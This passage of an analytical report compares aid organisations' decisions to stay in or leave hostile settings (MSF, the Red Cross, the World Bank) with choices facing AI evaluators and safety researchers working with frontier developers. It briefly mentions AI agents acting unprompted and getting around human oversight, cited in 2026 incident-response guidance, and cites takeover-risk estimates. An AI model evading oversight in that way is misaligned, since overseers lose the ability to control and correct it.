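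Few other organisations could do MSF's work in Somalia. An MSF director quoted in Africa in Fact's *Somalia* said that most of MSF's patients had no reasonable alternative. The World's *Doctors Without Borders pullout* (2016) reports that the Red Cross and other groups had been sending their complicated cases to MSF and were scrambling to find another way to treat the sickest children. Somalia also had a polio outbreak at the time, with 101 confirmed cases according to IPS (2013). The government said it was "deeply saddened" and promised a secure working environment.

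MSF resumed work in Somalia in May 2017, at a hospital in Galkayo, in the Puntland region (*International Activity Report 2017*). The country had remained very dangerous after MSF left. It was one of five countries that together had 93 of the world's 148 recorded major attacks on aid workers in 2015, according to Buth (2017) in *Insecurity*, an MSF paper on risk. However, a single hospital exposed far fewer staff than MSF's old programmes had.

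Buth also asks whether danger is always the real reason for staying away. He suspects that aid organisations have become more concerned with protecting themselves as they have grown. He describes a vicious circle in which caution reduces an agency's contact with the people it serves, so it knows less about their needs and becomes even less willing to take risks for them.

### Staying on a government's terms

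The UN's conduct in Sri Lanka shows how an organisation can stay and still fail the people it is there to help. In September 2008 the government, which was close to defeating the Tamil Tiger rebels, said it could no longer guarantee the safety of aid workers in rebel territory. The UN moved its international staff out of the war zone but remained in the capital. In the last months of the war, in 2009, its staff collected evidence of heavy civilian casualties, but senior officials chose not to publish the figures. A UN panel of experts later said as many as 40,000 civilians might have died.

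In November 2012 an internal review led by Charles Petrie, a former UN official, concluded that the UN had failed badly. It criticised the UN's habit of staying silent about abuses in exchange for humanitarian access. This silence gained the UN much less than it had expected, because the government went on obstructing aid to the war zone. Publishing the figures might still not have saved lives, since the government was determined to win and few powerful states wanted to stop it.

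On 24 December 2022, the Taliban government in Afghanistan ordered non-governmental organisations to stop Afghan women from coming to work. Several large groups, including Save the Children, CARE and the Norwegian Refugee Council, suspended their programmes, saying that they could not reach women and children without female staff. MSF kept its hospitals open, with women still working in them. By mid-January, some of the groups that had suspended work were resuming health programmes after officials assured them that women could continue in that sector. The suspensions may have helped bring about these assurances, but the Taliban also needed the clinics. The wider ban remained, and in April 2023 the Taliban extended it to the UN, which protested but stayed.

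In March 2025 Israel introduced registration rules that required international aid groups working in Gaza to hand over details of their Palestinian staff, and allowed officials to reject groups they accused of delegitimising Israel. Israel said it needed the names to keep out militants. Many groups feared for their employees, in a war that had already killed hundreds of aid workers. In January 2026 MSF said it was prepared to share some names, then refused because it had not received the assurances it wanted about its staff's safety. Israel then told MSF, which had refused this condition but had not chosen to leave, to end its work in Gaza by 28 February.

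Such rules are becoming more common. *Mind the Emergency Gap* (Richards and Buyse, 2025) describes states that once required little of aid groups but now impose controls rarely compatible with emergency work. The controls are often harshest where the state is fighting in the war.

### How officials see aid groups

Most accounts of these disputes come from the aid groups. For their 2025 article *Authoritarian practices on the rise*, Cunningham and Healy instead sought government officials' views on what shapes a state's attitude to international aid organisations during a crisis. Their researchers interviewed 20 to 30 officials in each of Bangladesh, the Kurdistan Region of Iraq, Chad and Italy. They also spoke to journalists, academics and local activists, and added desk studies of MSF's dealings with Afghanistan's new government, its history with especially difficult governments and its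 work with states during the Covid-19 pandemic.

The article first distinguishes authoritarian practices from regulatory ones. An authoritarian practice sabotages accountability by cutting off people's access to information or preventing them from speaking. A regulatory practice has an administrative purpose, like a customs check on imported drugs, though it may annoy aid workers just as much. Many restrictions are a mixture of the two. Cunningham and Healy think it more useful to examine what a government does than to label it authoritarian or democratic. Of their four cases, Italy, a liberal democracy, was the only clear example of a government prosecuting people for humanitarian work, in a dispute over migrants.

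They also distinguish tactical engagement, which solves immediate problems such as a visa or a tax form, from strategic engagement, which means building relationships with the people who make policy. Aid groups tend to neglect strategic engagement because the immediate problems are so pressing. In one country, a government department sent MSF ten letters ordering international staff to leave. People in the security agencies had drafted them after MSF ended the contracts of several doctors who were their friends, so the letters were not the campaign against the organisation that they seemed to be. Senior officials elsewhere in the government thought the letters improper and helped to get them withdrawn.

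If MSF had treated the letters as a decision by the country's leaders, it might have protested publicly or left. Cunningham and Healy found similar mistakes elsewhere. In Iraqi Kurdistan, aid workers blamed government policy for permit problems that probably came from individual officials' suspicions. In Chad, some local officials wanted aid groups to lobby the officials' superiors for them.

The evidence on public criticism comes from the review of MSF's history rather than the interviews. MSF's statements about what it had seen often angered governments and led to serious repercussions, including a small number of suspensions and expulsions. But speaking out didn't usually end the relationship for good, and MSF also ran large programmes in many of the same countries during calmer periods.

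How much officials will tolerate from an organisation depends partly on its legitimacy, meaning whether they see its presence as proper. Legitimacy can come from law, moral values, technical skill or a reputation for honesty. Some officials in Bangladesh believed that aid groups lied about their work to justify their funding, and were even plotting to create a separate state for Rohingya refugees. But another official remembered going to meet refugees in a forest and finding MSF's medics already working there. Officials often remembered a group's history in their country better than the group did. They were unimpressed when groups claimed to be above politics, and felt free to treat a group as an opponent if it got involved in something the government considered political.

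Local organisations generally had a harder time than international ones. In one of the four places, local activists were assaulted while international groups worked unhindered, and some activists doubted that these groups were on their side. An international group's good relations with a government may therefore be poor evidence of how that government treats its critics.

The study has limits. Both authors had worked with MSF for years, and Healy was on the staff of its research network. They wanted to find negotiations that had worked, so they chose places where MSF had managed to keep large programmes going. This makes the study a poor guide to when negotiation is hopeless. The interviews were confidential, so outsiders can't check them, and they recorded officials' opinions rather than testing whether any approach led to better access.

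### How far the comparison with AI goes

The rest of the evidence has similar weaknesses. It covers only a few cases, MSF itself published much of it, and nobody knows what would have happened if MSF had chosen differently. Agencies also tend to leave when conditions are at their worst, so conditions may improve afterwards for reasons unrelated to their departure.

Still, none of the four MSF departures clearly led the other side to give way. An evaluator that is thinking of acting on its own in leaving a developer should take this seriously. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a militia or a totalitarian government has less to fear from bad publicity than a company with customers and investors. But the other side could also usually get the service or the money from someone else, and a developer could easily be in the same position.

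The Rwandan case also suggests how a joint threat can fail. The 13 aid groups agreed on what they wanted but evidently not on what they would do if they didn't get it. The researchers who have signed a letter setting minimum conditions for evaluating AI models could have the same problem. Their position would be stronger if they agreed in advance who would refuse to work, and for how long, when a developer rejected the conditions.

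Afghanistan and Somalia are weaker guides to leaving on principle, since MSF left both mainly to keep its staff alive. AI evaluators may face lawsuits or lose contracts, but they don't face that kind of danger. North Korea is a closer comparison, because the government there blocked MSF from finding out whether its work did any good, then offered it a different job that suited the government better. A developer might similarly refuse to let an evaluator test for dangerous behaviour while offering to pay it to make the product more reliable, which could be useful but isn't what the evaluator was there to do.

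Cunningham and Healy's advice to find out who is behind a restriction also applies well to AI evaluation. If a developer won't let evaluators read its internal messages, the chief executive may have something to hide, or a security team may be applying its usual rule to outsiders. An evaluator should find out which before deciding how to respond. If the cause is the security team's rule, a senior contact at the company may be able to fix the problem quickly.

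Aid consists largely of goods that armed men can steal, whereas an AI evaluator provides findings and credibility, which are easier to guard as long as the evaluator controls what it publishes. Terry told The Global Observatory that in Somalia in the early 1990s her colleagues cut blankets in half so that they would be worthless to sell, but gunmen tore them out of people's hands anyway.

Some organisations are also easier to replace than others. Research cited by Richards and Buyse found that fewer than a dozen international organisations reliably try to work in the most dangerous places. An agency that leaves such a place can be fairly sure that much of its work there will stop. Qualified AI evaluators are also few, but developers employ many people with the same skills and can train more.

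The largest difference between aid work and AI safety work is who is harmed when an organisation leaves, and how soon. When MSF closed its Somali programmes, sick children began going without treatment almost at once, and MSF could estimate how many from the previous year's records. Much AI safety work is meant to prevent harms that haven't happened and may never happen. If an evaluator leaves, the only immediate effect may be that a report doesn't appear. This makes leaving seem much less harmful than it did in Somalia, even if the eventual harm is far greater.

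MSF was away from Afghanistan for five years and from Somalia for almost four, and both times it returned to medical problems it already knew how to treat. An evaluator that left a frontier AI developer for that long would return to models several generations newer. Its tests would no longer work, and perhaps no one at the company would remember why it had left.

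## How does a mandate limit the choice?

MSF set its own mandate. When its French section left the Rwandan refugee camps, it argued that a humanitarian organisation has no mandate except the one it gives itself. But treaties give the International Committee of the Red Cross a role, and the World Bank's founding agreement limits what it may consider when it lends. Many AI safety organisations also work under rules that others wrote and can change.

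### What a mandate does

A mandate can oblige an organisation to stay, as it does the government institutes that test AI models. An institute's staff can resign, but the institute remains and its minister can hire replacements. An evaluator working under contract has more freedom, because it normally has to finish the agreed work but can then leave.

A mandate can also forbid certain work, which sometimes decides whether an organisation leaves. MSF left North Korea when the only work the government would allow was importing drug ingredients, which MSF's mandate ruled out. A firm prohibition can also help an organisation in a negotiation, because there is little point in pressing its negotiators for something they have no power to give.

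The third effect of a mandate is to protect the organisation. A prison governor deciding whether to admit outsiders, or an AI company deciding whether to let them read its internal records, has to guess how they will use what they learn. The guess is much easier if the outsiders have published their rules and followed them for years. But this protects an organisation only if it keeps to its rules when they are inconvenient and the other side wants what it offers.

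Who can change the mandate also matters. States would have to agree on a new treaty to alter the Red Cross's role, while MSF's own members can rewrite its charter. The US commerce secretary changed the tasks of the American AI Safety Institute by issuing a statement.

### The Red Cross and MSF

The International Committee of the Red Cross is a private Swiss association, but every state has accepted the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which give it a role in war. In wars between states, its delegates are entitled to visit prisoners of war and talk to them without witnesses. Its position is weaker in civil wars, where the Conventions only allow it to offer its services and the government may refuse.

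The Red Cross gives up most public criticism to keep its access. Its delegates tell prison authorities what is wrong and ask them to fix it. It criticises a government publicly only if the violations are serious and repeated, its delegates saw them or reliable sources confirm them, private appeals have failed, and publicity would help the victims. It also reserves the right to publish a whole report if a government quotes parts of it misleadingly. AI evaluators could usefully copy this last rule, since developers may quote only the reassuring parts of an assessment.

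In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia refused to let prosecutors call a former Red Cross interpreter as a witness, because governments might stop admitting delegates who could later testify against them. AI evaluators have no comparable protection against being called to testify.

The Red Cross does sometimes speak out. Its prison visits in Myanmar stopped at the end of 2005, after the military government insisted on sending its own people with the delegates. In June 2007 the Red Cross publicly condemned the government for, among other things, forcing prisoners to carry supplies for the army. The visits resumed only in 2013, after the country had begun to open up politically, so the statement probably had little to do with their return. A treaty doesn't guarantee access either. Israel stopped Red Cross visits to Palestinian detainees after the Hamas attack of October 2023.

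MSF's first charter, adopted in 1971, forbade members to comment publicly on events or leaders in places that had accepted their help. Many members found this intolerable, and in 1985 Ethiopia expelled the French section for denouncing the forced resettlement of famine victims. By 1995 MSF's sections had agreed that speaking out about what they saw was part of their work.

MSF can therefore change its mind about staying silent much more easily than the Red Cross can. But governments find it harder to predict what MSF will say, and no treaty requires them to let MSF in. The two approaches can complement each other, with one organisation working quietly inside while another campaigns. Evaluators and campaign groups can divide the work on AI in the same way, but the campaign groups then depend on what the evaluators are allowed to publish.

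### The World Bank's ban on politics

The World Bank lends mainly to governments, including very bad ones. Its articles of agreement forbid it to interfere in a member's political affairs and require it to base its decisions only on economic considerations, not on a government's political character. The UN General Assembly had asked the Bank not to lend to South Africa because of apartheid, or to Portugal because of its colonial rule. The Bank relied on its articles when it lent to both in 1966.

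A coup is awkward for a lender with such a rule, because both cutting off the new rulers and continuing to pay them may look political. The Bank's policy OP 7.30 covers governments that took or kept power by unconstitutional means. It lets the Bank pause without staff having to decide whether the coup was justified. During the pause, staff consider practical matters, such as whether the new rulers control the country and accept its existing obligations, and how other countries and organisations are treating them.

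The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *World Bank Engagement in Situations of Conflict* evaluates the Bank's work in fiscal years 2010–20. The group reports to the Bank's board rather than its managers. The evaluation covers 23 countries and territories that were on the Bank's list of fragile places and had had medium or high levels of conflict since 2014. The Bank had approved 921 projects there, worth $58.3 billion, half of it in four countries. The evaluators did a case study of each place, analysed 186 investment projects and 55 policy loans, and held more than 200 interviews with managers, staff and clients. The interviews probably left out most of the people who had reason to object to the Bank's presence.

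The Bank's new commitments to conflict-affected countries rose from $2.7 billion in 2010 to $7.2 billion in 2019. These countries received 5% of all its new commitments in fiscal year 2010 and an average of 15% a year in 2015–20.

The Bank often couldn't do the work itself, so it paid UN agencies to do it. In Yemen, for example, the Houthi movement held the capital and most of the north, and anybody who wanted to run clinics there had to negotiate with it. According to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group, UN agencies were better able to negotiate with the Houthis than the Bank, which is built to deal with states. But the Bank and the agencies argued over how to account for money and how much danger to accept. The Bank tolerates less risk than the UN, which weighs possible losses against the lives it might save.

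The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group found that the Bank could reduce the damage from a political crisis by returning early. Six of the countries had a coup or similar break followed by a return to constitutional rule, and in five of them the Bank was the first development partner to re-engage. More than 80% of the emergency projects it approved during these transitions kept essential services going. But working with unelected rulers who were also fighting a war made the Bank appear to take sides, which hurt its reputation in several countries. The Group adds that doing nothing can also damage the Bank's reputation.

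In several cases, the Bank changed what it did instead of leaving. After the 2009 coup in Madagascar, it suspended payments and cut lending sharply but did more research and advisory work, which helped it understand the country's politics. After crises in Burundi, Guinea-Bissau and Myanmar, it stopped giving money directly to the governments' budgets, where officials could easily divert it, and paid for particular services instead. An AI evaluator could similarly refuse to comment on a developer's overall safety but continue to test for one specific danger.

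These findings support staying, but the evidence is incomplete. Only a small share of the Bank's projects in conflict areas are evaluated, and the group found that little is known about whether the Bank's work there makes local grievances worse. It is also easier to measure whether a clinic stays open than how much an unelected government benefits from the Bank's money.

The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *An Evaluation of the World Bank Group Strategy for Fragility* covers the Bank's 2020–25 strategy, using evidence from 42 countries in fiscal years 2015–24. It puts average World Bank financing in fragile and conflict-affected places at $15.2 billion a year in 2020–24, almost three times the earlier level. Much of the increase came from adding big borrowers such as Ethiopia, Nigeria and Ukraine to the list of such places. Efforts to prevent conflict had limited success, partly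 because the extra money often arrived after the fighting had started.

This evaluation is more critical of OP 7.30. The policy had helped the Bank through coups, but staff and others thought the Bank applied it inconsistently. The rules weren't clear enough about how to start, review or end a pause, which weakened the policy's main benefit of protecting the Bank from accusations of bias. Still, most comparable agencies had no such procedure at all. An AI safety organisation that wants a rule for pausing work should therefore decide in advance who can start a pause, when to review it and what would end it.

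Work through third parties, mainly UN agencies, had grown to about a fifth of the Bank's projects in these countries. This let the Bank stay involved during pauses under OP 7.30, and the projects did well compared with the Bank's usual ones. But the evaluators couldn't tell whether the third-party projects were good value, because the Bank didn't give them the cost data. They recommended setting time limits and an exit plan from the start, so that temporary arrangements wouldn't become permanent.

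### Mandates as excuses for silence

Critics of neutral organisations suspect that "our mandate doesn't allow it" often means "we would rather not", and they are sometimes right. In October 1942 the Red Cross committee considered a public appeal about the wartime treatment of civilians, when its members already knew a good deal about the murder of the Jews. No treaty forbade the appeal, but they decided against it, largely because they feared for their work with prisoners of war and because the Swiss government was opposed. The Red Cross has since called its response to the Holocaust the greatest failure in its history.

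The World Bank long treated corruption as a political matter that its articles prevented it from discussing. In 1996 its president, James Wolfensohn, called corruption a cancer and made it part of the Bank's work, on the grounds that it harmed economic development. The Bank did this without amending its articles, which it had been reading more narrowly than it needed to.

The Bank still has some of this caution. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group found that the Bank's studies of conflict sometimes avoided frank discussion of openly political causes, such as corruption or elite capture of the state. This was partly because the Bank shares these studies widely and has to keep working with the governments concerned. Country managers might understand the politics well, but the teams designing projects often couldn't see that information. The evaluators recommended storing sensitive analysis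 securely and sharing it with selected staff, which would improve the Bank's decisions without making it more outspoken.

Private criticism can be a good substitute for public criticism, but outsiders can't easily check whether it works. Red Cross delegates saw abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq in October 2003 and complained to the American authorities. Soldiers kept abusing prisoners after the visit, and the public found out in April 2004 from leaked photographs. The Red Cross was following its own rules when it stayed silent in public, not making an excuse for inaction, but its private complaints didn't achieve enough.

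An organisation that blames its mandate for its silence should be able to point to the words that forbid it to speak. If the mandate permits silence but doesn't require it, the organisation has made a choice and should defend it as one. An evaluator whose contract bars it from publishing a finding can justify its silence better than one that stays silent to avoid annoying the developer, although the first evaluator did agree to the contract.

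### An American institute under three names

The US AI Safety Institute's mandate changed while it was still working. President Biden had it set up within NIST after his 2023 executive order on AI. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, published in May 2024, sets out the principles behind the institute's work, which are that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science.

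In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". In September 2026 Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The institute then took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

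| Name | Stated purpose | Risks it names | International role |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute, until June 2025 | Advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice and support others working on it | Risks from advanced AI in general | Build a network of safety institutes |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, from June 2025 | Be industry's main contact in government for testing, and help write voluntary standards | "Demonstrable" national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and flaws in rivals' AI | Oppose burdensome foreign regulation and secure US dominance of standards |
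| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, from autumn 2026 | As in 2025 | As in 2025 | As in 2025 |

The important change on paper therefore came in 2025. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 task list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The 2025 change was also less complete than Lutnick's language suggested. In August 2024, under Biden, NIST (2024) already described the institute's job as helping to "accelerate safe AI innovation", and testing for dangerous capabilities continued after the 2025 change of name.

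The testing expanded. On 5 May 2026 the institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its older ones to fit the new priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weakened safeguards so that it could see what the models could do when they didn't refuse. Outside evaluators seldom get this kind of access from so many companies.

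Meanwhile, the institute had trouble keeping a director. In April the government chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that he was out after four days. It cites The Washington Post's account that White House officials disliked his ties to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. Burns had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares for the job. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports a milder account from the Commerce Department, that it picked somebody else while Burns was still being brought on board.

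That person was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after about three months, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), and the director of NIST took over as acting head. Burns had given up his shares and still lost the post, which may discourage other people with experience at a leading developer from applying.

The institute also lost some control over its findings. In June, officials told it to stop publishing reports on its model tests while the government carried out Trump's executive order of 2 June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, adds that the institute was expected to keep testing privately. The executive order assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to design a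 classified test of models' hacking ability, which some officials thought duplicated the institute's work. Republican senator Ted Budd objected in a letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), asking the White House to let the institute carry on alongside the other agencies and publish its research as far as possible.

It still published some assessments. On 17 July NIST (2026) released one of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, which it judged was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anybody can download) at the time of the model's release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published six days later, found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the best American models. Both reports assessed Chinese models and included American ones for comparison.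 If this pattern reflects the June instruction, the public still gets reports that embarrass foreign companies but not ones that might embarrass American companies.

The institute also kept publishing methods. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that test whether models help people with potentially dangerous work. The set came out in October from a partnership with the company Scale AI, which the institute had announced in February 2025, before it was renamed twice. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is draft guidance, open for comment until 22 February, on measuring "uplift", or how much more a person can do with a model's help.

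More surprisingly, the institute has returned to one of the safety movement's main worries. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) gives developers ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that take significant actions without being told to and get around human oversight. The institute's listed tasks, which are only examples, do not mention this risk. The incidents of 2026 seem to have done more to bring the subject back than any change to the mandate.

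In November the Associated Press reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). That claim is too sweeping. Two anonymous former officials also told the AP that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politics would affect the findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring the institute more influence and money. The institute's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

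By staying, the institute kept its testing work, its agreements with companies, its partnership with Britain and at least some of its expertise. It lost its stated commitment to safety, stable leadership and much of its freedom to tell the public what it finds. The testing may still make models safer, because developers can fix the problems the institute reports and officials learn what the models can do. But outsiders can't check how often either happens.

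Staying in 2025 looks like a reasonable decision for the staff. If they had resigned over the new name, the government would have had fewer people able to test the models that arrived in 2026. The June instruction was a better reason to reconsider, at least for staff who had stayed to inform the public. It could not be seen from the official task lists alone, since neither the 2025 nor the 2026 list forbids the institute to publish. The institute also had little legal protection against such changes, because in May 2026 Congress had still not given it a permanent basis in law.

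### Other limits on AI bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute has more money but, as the government said when it set the institute up in 2023, it is not a regulator. Companies may be more willing to show it their models because it can't fine them for what it finds, but they can also ignore its advice. Its remit has also narrowed. Fortune (2025) reported that when the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name, it said the institute would no longer work on bias or AI-fueled disinformation. People who care about those problems have to take them to another body, even if they have good relations with the institute.

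The United Nations created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. The General Assembly limited its scope to non-military matters and asked for assessments that inform policy without prescribing it. The panel can summarise research on how well models find software flaws, but its mandate doesn't cover an army's use of those models or autonomous weapons, one of the issues over which the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. This restriction probably made it easier for governments to agree to the panel. Members who consider the omission serious don't have to resign over it, because they can still write about military AI under their own names.

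Many American AI safety groups are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which forbids them to support or oppose candidates for public office. Such a charity could not have campaigned for pro-safety candidates in the 2026 midterm elections, even if it thought the result mattered more than all its research. People who want to campaign for candidates usually set up a separate organisation under different tax rules, and donors can't deduct what they give to it.

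Charities may, however, do a limited amount of lobbying on legislation, so charitable status doesn't require an AI safety group to stay silent on the AI bills in Congress. Most charities can choose a formula that allows them to spend 20% of their first $500,000 of annual spending on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million a year can therefore spend $250,000 on lobbying, of which no more than a quarter may go on urging the general public to contact legislators. Testimony that a congressional committee has requested in writing doesn't count towards the limit, and neither does balanced research that sets out the facts fully, even if it reaches a conclusion about a bill.

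## Should safety organisations work with developers they consider dangerous?

Most AI safety groups can refuse to work with frontier developers. METR could finish its current projects and take on no more, and a researcher can turn down a job at OpenAI. People who think these companies may be building something catastrophic disagree, sometimes bitterly, about whether to help them build it more safely.

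### Arguments over working inside

Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024) argues for refusing. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) Ellen, who campaigns to restrict AI companies, gives four reasons. Safety researchers can't catch up, because the companies keep building more complicated models and connecting them to more outside systems. Their methods for inspecting or steering models also make those models easier to sell. Competition pushes companies towards commercial work, and managers can order safety researchers to do it or leave. Finally, a visible safety team helps a company recruit idealists, lobby politicians and reassure customers, which Ellen calls safety-washing.

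Safety research has helped a developer's business before. Researchers worried about safety helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. OpenAI later used this method to turn a raw language model into ChatGPT. Ellen's evidence that managers divert safety researchers to product work is much weaker. He had heard third-hand that Google was making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their hours on its Gemini models, but he couldn't confirm it.

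80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, disagreed. It thought a job at one of these companies, even outside the safety teams, could be the best step for some of its readers, though its guidance also told them to take great care. Ellen objected that many people would apply straight from its job board without reading the guidance. The board listed jobs such as prompt engineer and IT support, which have little to do with safety.

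Other replies argued that if a worried researcher refuses the job, someone less worried will take it and the safety-washing will continue anyway. One commenter preferred ordinary engineering jobs to safety ones, because an engineer may see more of what the company is building, and colleagues can't dismiss an engineer's fears as part of the job.

Ellen answered that one refusal achieves little, but that a whole community would notice if 80,000 Hours and similar groups stopped recommending these jobs. Ellen is probably right that the companies would lose some credibility. Their hiring would suffer less, because they can recruit from far more people than those who read career advice about AI risk.

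Ellen's critics also said that only insiders could blow the whistle if a company became reckless. Ellen replied that he knew of no researcher who had done so, and one critic answered that there was nothing to report yet because current models weren't dangerous enough. Ellen thought that waiting for obvious danger would leave almost no time to act. It makes sense for insiders who stay mainly to raise the alarm to decide beforehand what would justify doing so.

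### Pressure from outside

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligent AI for over two decades, wants governments to stop the AI race without waiting for the companies to agree. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, warns policymakers against any plan that needs the consent of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Yudkowsky and Soares expect company heads to object to the plan they think is right, a global halt. They also think Altman has little power to help, because Microsoft and his own company would resist if he tried to close OpenAI and might replace him, and if he succeeded, a rival would carry on.

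They would rather governments consulted experts in making chips, building data centres and checking that foreign countries comply. They don't trust most company heads to keep a bargain. If a government really needs a company head, they suggest, with low confidence, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as the least bad choice.

Safety organisations can follow this advice and still test a company's models and publish the results, but they can't give the company a veto. That is awkward for evaluators who need the company's consent to get access. The advice is also partly out of date, because in 2026 the heads of the leading developers called for slower development themselves. But the accord they signed at the White House was voluntary and had no penalties, so Yudkowsky and Soares could reasonably remain suspicious.

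Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the AI-risk campaign group the Future of Life Institute, thinks the AI safety field has split over whether to race to build superintelligence. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), he describes a Camp A that considers superintelligence inevitable and wants its own company or country to build it first, safely, and a Camp B that opposes any race to build it. Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding standards like those for medicines.

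People from both camps, including Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI. A 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Tegmark invited the head of every American frontier developer to sign, and none did.

Tegmark's camps don't match the division between insiders and outsiders. Someone can test a developer's models while supporting a ban, and Tegmark says that taking a company's money doesn't reliably predict a person's camp. Several readers objected that two camps were too few. One proposed a third group, which doubts that either alignment research or a campaign to stop the race will succeed and wants to fund both. Another called this group "fake", arguing that almost everyone who claims to belong to it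 really supports racing, but conceded that this could be wrong.

Outside pressure can achieve something even when very few people apply it. ControlAI, a campaign group, had one person working to influence Canada's parliament. Advocates credit him with persuading a cross-party group of MPs to sign a statement on superintelligence and with prompting a series of hearings. But outsiders usually have to compete with the companies for officials' time. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior European Commission officials in 2023, including 84 with industry and 12 with civil society.

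Some critics think a safety-minded developer would do the most good by shutting down and announcing that it doesn't know how to make its technology safe. Governments would find it hard to ignore such an announcement from a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Rivals often say they would slow down if others did, and a shutdown would make this excuse harder to use.

One objection is that a company that has shut down can't do safety research. Supporters reply that it could stop building frontier models and spend its remaining money on safety research and international coordination. Investors might sue, but supporters think Anthropic, at least, could do this legally because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh the public interest against profit. Sceptics expect the public to conclude that the company stopped because it was losing money and used safety as an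 excuse.

A company can shut down only once, so a lot depends on whether any government is ready to respond. That makes shutting down a poor idea in most years, though perhaps not all. Supporters also ask developers who reject the idea what conditions would make them shut down, and how anyone would know those conditions had arrived. A developer that describes itself as safety-minded should be able to answer.

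### Ryan Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt has tried to quantify how much political effort matters. He was chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR now lists him among its technical staff. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Greenblatt ranked second among 413 entries for the accuracy of his AI forecasts in 2025. That is a good record, but it covers questions that had an answer within a year, unlike the chance of AI taking control from humanity.

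Greenblatt's scale runs from Plan A, in which countries enforce a strong international agreement and slow down development, to Plan D, in which perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place. Plan D is roughly the present situation.

| | Takeover risk under Plan D | Takeover risk under Plan A | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | about 45% | about 7% | 84% |
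| Revised estimate, 2026 | about 45% | about 19% | 58% |

These figures are one researcher's judgement, and they are unstable. His estimate for the best case nearly tripled in the revision, even though nobody had tried Plan A. The best case may also be hard to reach. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario Greenblatt helped write in 2026, depends on the United States and China reaching an agreement by 2029.

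Suppose, for illustration, that the revised figures are right and that a campaign raises the chance of getting Plan A instead of Plan D by one percentage point. The overall risk then falls by 0.01 × (45 − 19), or about a quarter of a percentage point. To do as much good, a safety team would have to cut the risk under Plan D from 45% to about 44.7%. Both seem possible for a talented group, though nobody could measure either effect.

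Greenblatt's numbers therefore support putting more effort into politics, but they don't show that safety staff should leave the companies. His 45% risk estimate assumes that about ten people in each company are working on safety, so the risk might be higher without them. Anyone who favours a mass departure would have to argue that it would raise the chance of an international agreement enough to outweigh the loss of their safety work.

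### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains that Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other director. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this closer partnership in reply. It expected the partnership to bring more benefit than the money.

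Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He meant to argue for alignment research, careful study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy would review the partnership informally every year and more thoroughly at the end, asking among other things whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did.

It also disclosed conflicts of interest. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

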